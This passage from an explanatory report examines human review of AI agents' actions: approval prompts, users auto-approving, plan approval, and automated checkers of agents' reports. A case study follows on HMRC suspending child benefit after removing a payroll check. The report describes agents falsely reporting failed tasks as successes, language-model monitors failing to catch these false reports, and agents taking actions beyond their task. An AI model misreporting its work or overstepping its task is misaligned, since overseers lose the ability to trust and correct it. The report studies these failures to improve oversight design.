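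Letting people set rules in advance does not solve the problem either. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided beforehand which kinds of action the agent could take freely, which it had to ask about and which it could never take. This protected them less well than the ordinary design, in which a person answers requests as they come up. Agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task. Only 15 ran automatically, and participants had approved the other 133 when asked. (The count leaves out the actions that people refused, so it does not mean that they approved 90% of what they saw.)

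Some users stop reviewing agents' requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a user asked to allow `python3 setup.py` can't tell from the request what the file contains. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

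### What a reviewer needs to see

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the typical request shows the reviewer only a raw command on a single line. For the Meridian task, the reviewer would see a request to set one field of one record to "Closed Won", then a request to send an email that mentions $132,000. Both look reasonable, and a sales manager could read them carefully and still miss the old exchange rate because neither request shows it.

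Users can approve the agent's plan instead of each action. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests, and infers that they read plans carefully. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the plan, but the gap is large. When data moves between systems, however, plan approval comes too early to catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying out the plan. For example, "Convert the amount at the current rate" is a good plan, but the agent then takes the wrong rate, 1.10, from the spreadsheet.

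The review therefore has to come after the agent has chosen the values it will use and before it takes any action that is hard to reverse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time hides their combined effect, which a full log shows only to someone willing to piece it together. It proposes that an approval request should restate what the user wanted, apply to one exact action, show the combined effect and make its claims easy to check.

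For Meridian, a single screen could do this by showing the original instruction, the deal's full name beside the two similar ones, the email's recipients, and the line "€120,000 × 1.10, rate of 10 January; a newer rate of 25 January exists". A reviewer would see the mistake in seconds. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, should fetch the dates and the competing records, because an agent that has mistaken 1.10 for the current rate will describe it as current. The design is promising, but nobody seems to have measured how many wrong values people catch with a screen like this.

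The agent also has to ask for confirmation less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests showing whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation when it can't. The agent could then mark the deal as won without asking, since somebody can change it back, and ask only before it sends the email. It could also prepare all 200 invoices without asking and ask only about payments, which a manager approves anyway under separation of duties.

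### Choosing which reports to check

A company could also have a program pick out doubtful reports for a person to read. In Advani's experiments, language models that read the agent's record of its work did this badly. Given one false report of success and one true one, the best of five models would have ranked the false one as more suspicious less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Describing the task to them in full did not help much. They took confident closing sentences as evidence of success, even though false reports contain them. The five models were older, and newer ones may do better.

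A much simpler program that learned from past cases which words tend to go with false reports did better than the language models. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of the customer-service conversations, it caught 72% of the false reports, compared with 13% for the best language model. Half of its flags were false alarms. It also needs examples from the same kind of work. A version trained on airline conversations did poorly on retail ones.

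That 72% depends on false reports being rare. They made up about 7% of the conversations the program checked. For the agent that completes 65% of its tasks, they would make up 28% of all "done" reports, and flagging 10% of those reports could catch at most about a third of the false ones, even with no false alarms. A company using that agent would do better to check everything or take the task away from it.

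In *RUIBench*, a fresh model that saw only the last camera images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The contrast with Advani's judges suggests that a checker should look at the result rather than the agent's account of it, though these figures don't show how often the model would also reject good work. When the robot's agent was told which of its actions had failed, it still reported 81.2% of its failures as successes, down from 87.5%, since every action can succeed in a task that fails.

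Business data is easier to check than camera images because a program can read the finished records directly and compare them with the request. It would find that INC_051 had not changed, that there was a new incident nobody had asked for, and that Helen Zhou had no new case. It would not find the $132,000 unless somebody had also specified that the newest exchange rate applies.

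## Child benefit and travel records: a check removed by the UK tax authority

Between August and October 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. About 14,400 of them turned out to be entitled to it. In a pilot the previous year, HMRC had checked payroll records before suspending anyone. For the rollout, it moved that check to the end of the process.

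Analysts matched the records of two government departments, and HMRC staff suspended the payments by hand. No AI agent was involved. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

### What a missing return journey means

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. A family can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so one that moves abroad without telling HMRC may keep receiving money for years. HMRC had no reliable way to find such families. The Home office, the interior ministry, had records of who flew in and out of the UK, and in 2021 the two departments began to discuss using them. They did not find a legal basis until 2023, and the law they chose required a pilot first.

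HMRC sent claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office. The Home Office compared these with its travel records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

The travel records come mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they show that somebody intended to fly. The UK doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals was not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. A claimant who cancelled a trip at the last minute could therefore appear to have left. Others left but came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the matching did not cover. Some people from Northern Ireland flew out from there, flew back to the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border, where nobody recorded them.

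This is a semantic error. In the Home Office's data, a departure without a return means that no airline reported a return, but HMRC treated it as a sign that the claimant was still away. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a mother who never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and a woman who missed her flight to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Neither woman travelled, although their bookings were real and the data may have arrived intact.

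The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not settle where somebody lived, and HMRC's chief executive later told MPs that the data "should only be the start of an enquiry", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. But HMRC suspended the payment at the start of each enquiry, so families lost money before HMRC had asked them any questions.

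### From the pilot to the rollout

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, for which the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then searched the PAYE payroll tax system for signs that the claimant had kept a UK job during or after the supposed absence. This removed 527 matches, or 12%. Simpler checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed another 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries.

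HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit for the rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, since a payment may be a pension or come from an international employer. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analytical and policy staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the enquiry because they thought it too complicated for new staff to do at the start. The Treasury said in UK Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025) that HMRC had left the check out "in order to streamline the process" and meant to test employment later.

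HMRC formally kept the check but moved it to after the suspension, so it could no longer prevent a wrongful suspension, only end one.

No senior official considered that difference. An internal audit found that no single official was responsible for the exercise and that HMRC had not formally assessed the risk. The cross-government board that reviews such data sharing did not know about the change either. In May 2025 HMRC decided to drop the early check, which had helped to produce the pilot's results. A month later it cited those results when it asked the board to support a wider rollout. HMRC had no duty to tell the board about the change, and the board's remit covered the sharing of data but not what a department does with it afterwards.

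HMRC opened between 200 and about 430 enquiries a week in August and early September, then scaled up quickly. It realised something was wrong in mid-October, when calls from claimants rose, but it still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It opened about 40% of all enquiries in that week and the one before. HMRC stopped opening new ones at the end of October.

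A slower start would have helped. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and gave claimants a month to reply. When it scaled up in mid-September, more than half of those claimants still had time to reply. If HMRC had waited until mid-October for their replies, it would have learned, while the number affected was still small, what share of the suspended families were eligible.

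### Does the missing check explain the failure?

The usual explanation, given by Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), is that the payroll check was at fault. This is partly right, and the National Audit Office's figures from April 2026 make it possible to test the explanation.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
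| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (12.6%), before suspension | 5,327 (22.4%), after suspension |
| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 (33.7%) | 8,829 (37.1%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (53.7%) | 9,010 (37.9%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (2.6%) |

If the early check had removed the same share of matches as in the pilot, it would have spared about 3,000 of the 14,156 eligible claimants. HMRC later ran a simplified version, which cleared 5,327 of them. It did not clear the other 8,829, perhaps because they were self-employed or had no job.

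Most of those 8,829 could have been expected from the pilot, which had the same problem. A third of the pilot's matches were eligible claimants whom the payroll check had missed, and HMRC suspended all 1,411 of these claimants. If HMRC had repeated the pilot exactly on 23,794 matches, it would still have suspended about 8,000 eligible families. It had treated the pilot as a success because the 61% hit rate was higher than usual, and few people outside HMRC heard about the other 39%.

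Subtracting those 8,000 and the 3,000 whom the check would have spared leaves about 3,000 of the 14,156. Several other changes could account for these remaining 3,000.

The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout accidentally looked back over five years. A longer period contains more trips, and so more chances for a return to go unrecorded. If 1% of trips lack a record of return and a family takes two a year, the chance of at least one gap is about 2% over one year (1 − 0.99²) and about 10% over five (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The longer period also brought in parents whose supposed absence was before their child was born and so had no bearing on the claim.

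HMRC found out about the five years only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants whom the Home Office matched was consistent with the pilot, so HMRC had seen no sign of a change. Oddly, a period five times as long produced no more matches, and HMRC has not explained why. A match rate, like a count of records, can stay the same while the meaning of a match changes.

HMRC also changed how it judged eligibility. From late October it let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without documents. HMRC thinks this accounts for the lower share of ineligible claimants, and the National Audit Office agrees that it probably lowered the standard of proof. The simplified payroll check also favoured claimants. Some people whom HMRC counted as eligible in 2025 might therefore have failed in 2024. HMRC probably also counted some eligible people as ineligible, because it ends the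 claims of people who don't reply.

Northern Ireland accounts for little of the total, although its families were especially badly affected. Of the 826 claimants there, 744 (90%) were eligible. Excluding all 826 would lower the eligible share of the whole rollout by only about one percentage point.

The letters made the problem worse. People recorded as travelling to the European Economic Area, probably most of the recipients, received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions, while others received six pages. HMRC had not tested the longer form or consulted its own customer service specialists. It also asked for tickets showing the dates of leaving and re-entering the country, which someone who had never boarded would struggle to supply.

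Like the pilot, the rollout suspended payments before contacting people, but it did so to more than six times as many families. Because payments were suspended first, each false match caused a loss of income.

### "Continues to work as expected"

In mid-November 2025, after HMRC had begun apologising to families, it sent the Cabinet Office an internal report on the scheme, which The Detail obtained through a freedom of information request. The report said that the exchange of data with the Home Office "continues to work as expected and agreed" and still predicted that about 64% of the cases would prove ineligible.

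The first statement may well have been true, because the Home Office had returned the matches that the agreement allowed, and even the accidental five-year period was within its terms. The exchange would have met that standard even if every claimant on the list had still been living in the UK.

Other HMRC figures already contradicted the prediction that 64% of the 23,794 cases would be ineligible. That would have left at most about 8,600 eligible, but by mid-November HMRC had confirmed roughly 10,800 as eligible. The prediction could only have held if it left out the people whom the payroll check had cleared, and even among the rest, only about half were ultimately found ineligible.

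HMRC had few measures that could have warned it sooner. It tracked losses prevented and the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims, but had no targets for how claimants fared. It monitored complaints only for child benefit as a whole, and these did not increase. The number of calls it handled was a more useful measure, rising from 4 for every 100 open enquiries in the week beginning 15 September to 13 two weeks later. If HMRC had set a fixed limit on that ratio, it could have paused the rollout about two weeks before it noticed the problem.

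Early results can also mislead. The Detail reported that by the end of December HMRC had found more than 17,000 of the families eligible and only 1,019, or 4.3%, ineligible. That share was low partly because HMRC had wrongly counted cases that it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Timing also lowered it, because eligible families phone at once, while HMRC must wait before closing the case of someone who never answers. In the corrected figures, 8% of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible, and 41% of those closed by the end of February.

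The latest count, from 27 July 2026, is in a letter from HMRC's chief executive published by the UK Parliament. HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 (39%) ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. The number found ineligible had fallen from 9,600 in February as people challenged the decisions.

### Asking before suspending

HMRC began repairing the process within two to four weeks of noticing the problem. It trained the temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check, which they finished for all open cases by 14 November, and it backdated the payments it restored. HMRC could do this because, unlike the telecom company with the repair bot, it still had people who could do the work. The repair also suggests that HMRC could have simplified the check in May instead of removing it.

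A second rollout began in March 2026 with a different order of steps. HMRC first checks payroll records and excludes people with a continuing UK job. It also excludes parents whose child was born after the absence and people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. It then writes to the remaining claimants, who have a month to reply while the payments continue. HMRC suspends the payments only if they don't reply, and then allows another month before deciding. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in the matching. Claimants must supply two kinds of evidence instead of four and can upload it online.

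Waiting a month before suspending child benefit costs HMRC little, about £117 for a claim with one child. HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million in the first rollout, or about £6,300 per ineligible claim, so a month's delay gives up roughly 2% of the saving, and HMRC may recover some of that later. HMRC suspended payments first because few claimants in the pilot had attended the telephone interviews it offered, and the internal report argued that a suspension prompts people to get in touch. The new process still uses suspension to put pressure on claimants who ignore a letter.

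HMRC limited new enquiries to 50 a week at first and 100 from late April, while a separate team checked the handling of every case. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100, so the weekly number must later have risen well above 100. It had closed only about 650, and the claimants in almost half of those were ineligible.

HMRC compares this with the 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% includes people with UK jobs, whom the new process removes at the start. Excluding them, about half of the first rollout's claimants were also ineligible, so the figures don't yet show that the other changes have improved the selection. Later figures may show an improvement, since cases of ineligible people take longer to close. Eligible families are already clearly better off, because a false match now usually means a letter and some paperwork instead of lost income.

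### HMRC's case for the matching

The matching does find people who should not be receiving the benefit. HMRC stopped about 9,300 such claims in the first rollout, and its older methods had missed people who left the UK without telling any part of HMRC. HMRC argues that asking every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time would burden far more people than the matching does. This is a fair point, since the first rollout reached about one family in 290.

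It probably pays for itself as well. HMRC estimated from the pilot that this and some smaller checks would save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect at least 3 to 1. Even with half the savings and twice the cost, the return would be about 3.5 to 1.

In the first year, HMRC saved £60 million from about 9,500 ineligible claims, well short of the £128 million from 20,475 claims it had assumed. The saving per claim, about £6,300, was almost exactly as planned, so the shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible claims. At the pilot's hit rate of 61%, finding 20,475 would have taken about 33,600 enquiries, but HMRC had to stop after 23,794, and its hit rate was lower. The £6,300 is an estimate equal to about four and a half years of payments for one child, so it presumably depends on how long HMRC thinks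 the payments would otherwise have continued.

In September 2026 HMRC told Parliament that it expected to save less than the £350 million it had forecast over five years. To make up some of the difference, it wants to search a longer period for absences, as it previously did by mistake, but with a safeguard against counting absences from before the claim began.

None of these figures includes the harm to eligible families, who went without income and had to prove where they lived. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, which it cites as a sign that the harm was limited. But people had to ask for compensation and show a loss, so the sum is weak evidence of how much harm was done to those who received nothing.

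The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, opened an inquiry and took written evidence until 3 July, according to its *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), but it appears not to have published conclusions. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, praised the pilot as innovative but criticised the first rollout, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had suspended payments to more eligible claimants than it needed to, but that this should not deter it from trying new methods.

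### Checks that look redundant

The faults in the travel data are specific to this case, but organisations using AI agents could easily remove a check in the same way HMRC did. In the pilot, seven out of eight payroll checks changed nothing, and each took an experienced person's time. A manager who has to handle many more cases with newer staff will naturally look to save time on those checks, especially if a later step seems to do the same job.

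Suppose the company that buys the ventilation filters tries out an agent on 20 invoices a day, while a clerk compares each supplier's bank details with those on the last invoice. In three months the clerk finds two discrepancies, both harmless. When the agent takes over all 200 invoices a day, the company moves the comparison to the end of the month, when the accountants reconcile the payments anyway. They will find a fraudster's account number as reliably as the clerk would have, but only after the money has gone. HMRC could backdate the benefit it owed, but the company may not be able to recover its payment.

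The number of errors a check catches in a pilot also doesn't reliably predict how many it will catch later, because the data may change. HMRC's payroll check cleared 13% of matches in the pilot and 22% in the rollout. Part of the rise comes from the more lenient version of the check, but the longer search period probably contributed too. If staff had run the original check on a random tenth of the matches in August, a similar jump could have led them to discover, before the scale-up, that the search period was five years. A company that can't keep checking everything its agent does can check a random share and investigate when the catch rate rises.

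Agents might make such checks easier to keep, since HMRC dropped its own for lack of experienced staff and an agent can look up a payroll record at any hour. The check still has to use a source other than the travel record, because a second agent that reads only that record will find the same departure and the same missing return. HMRC's staff approved every suspension, but without the payroll data they had little to compare with the travel record. People who approve an agent's actions are often in the same position.
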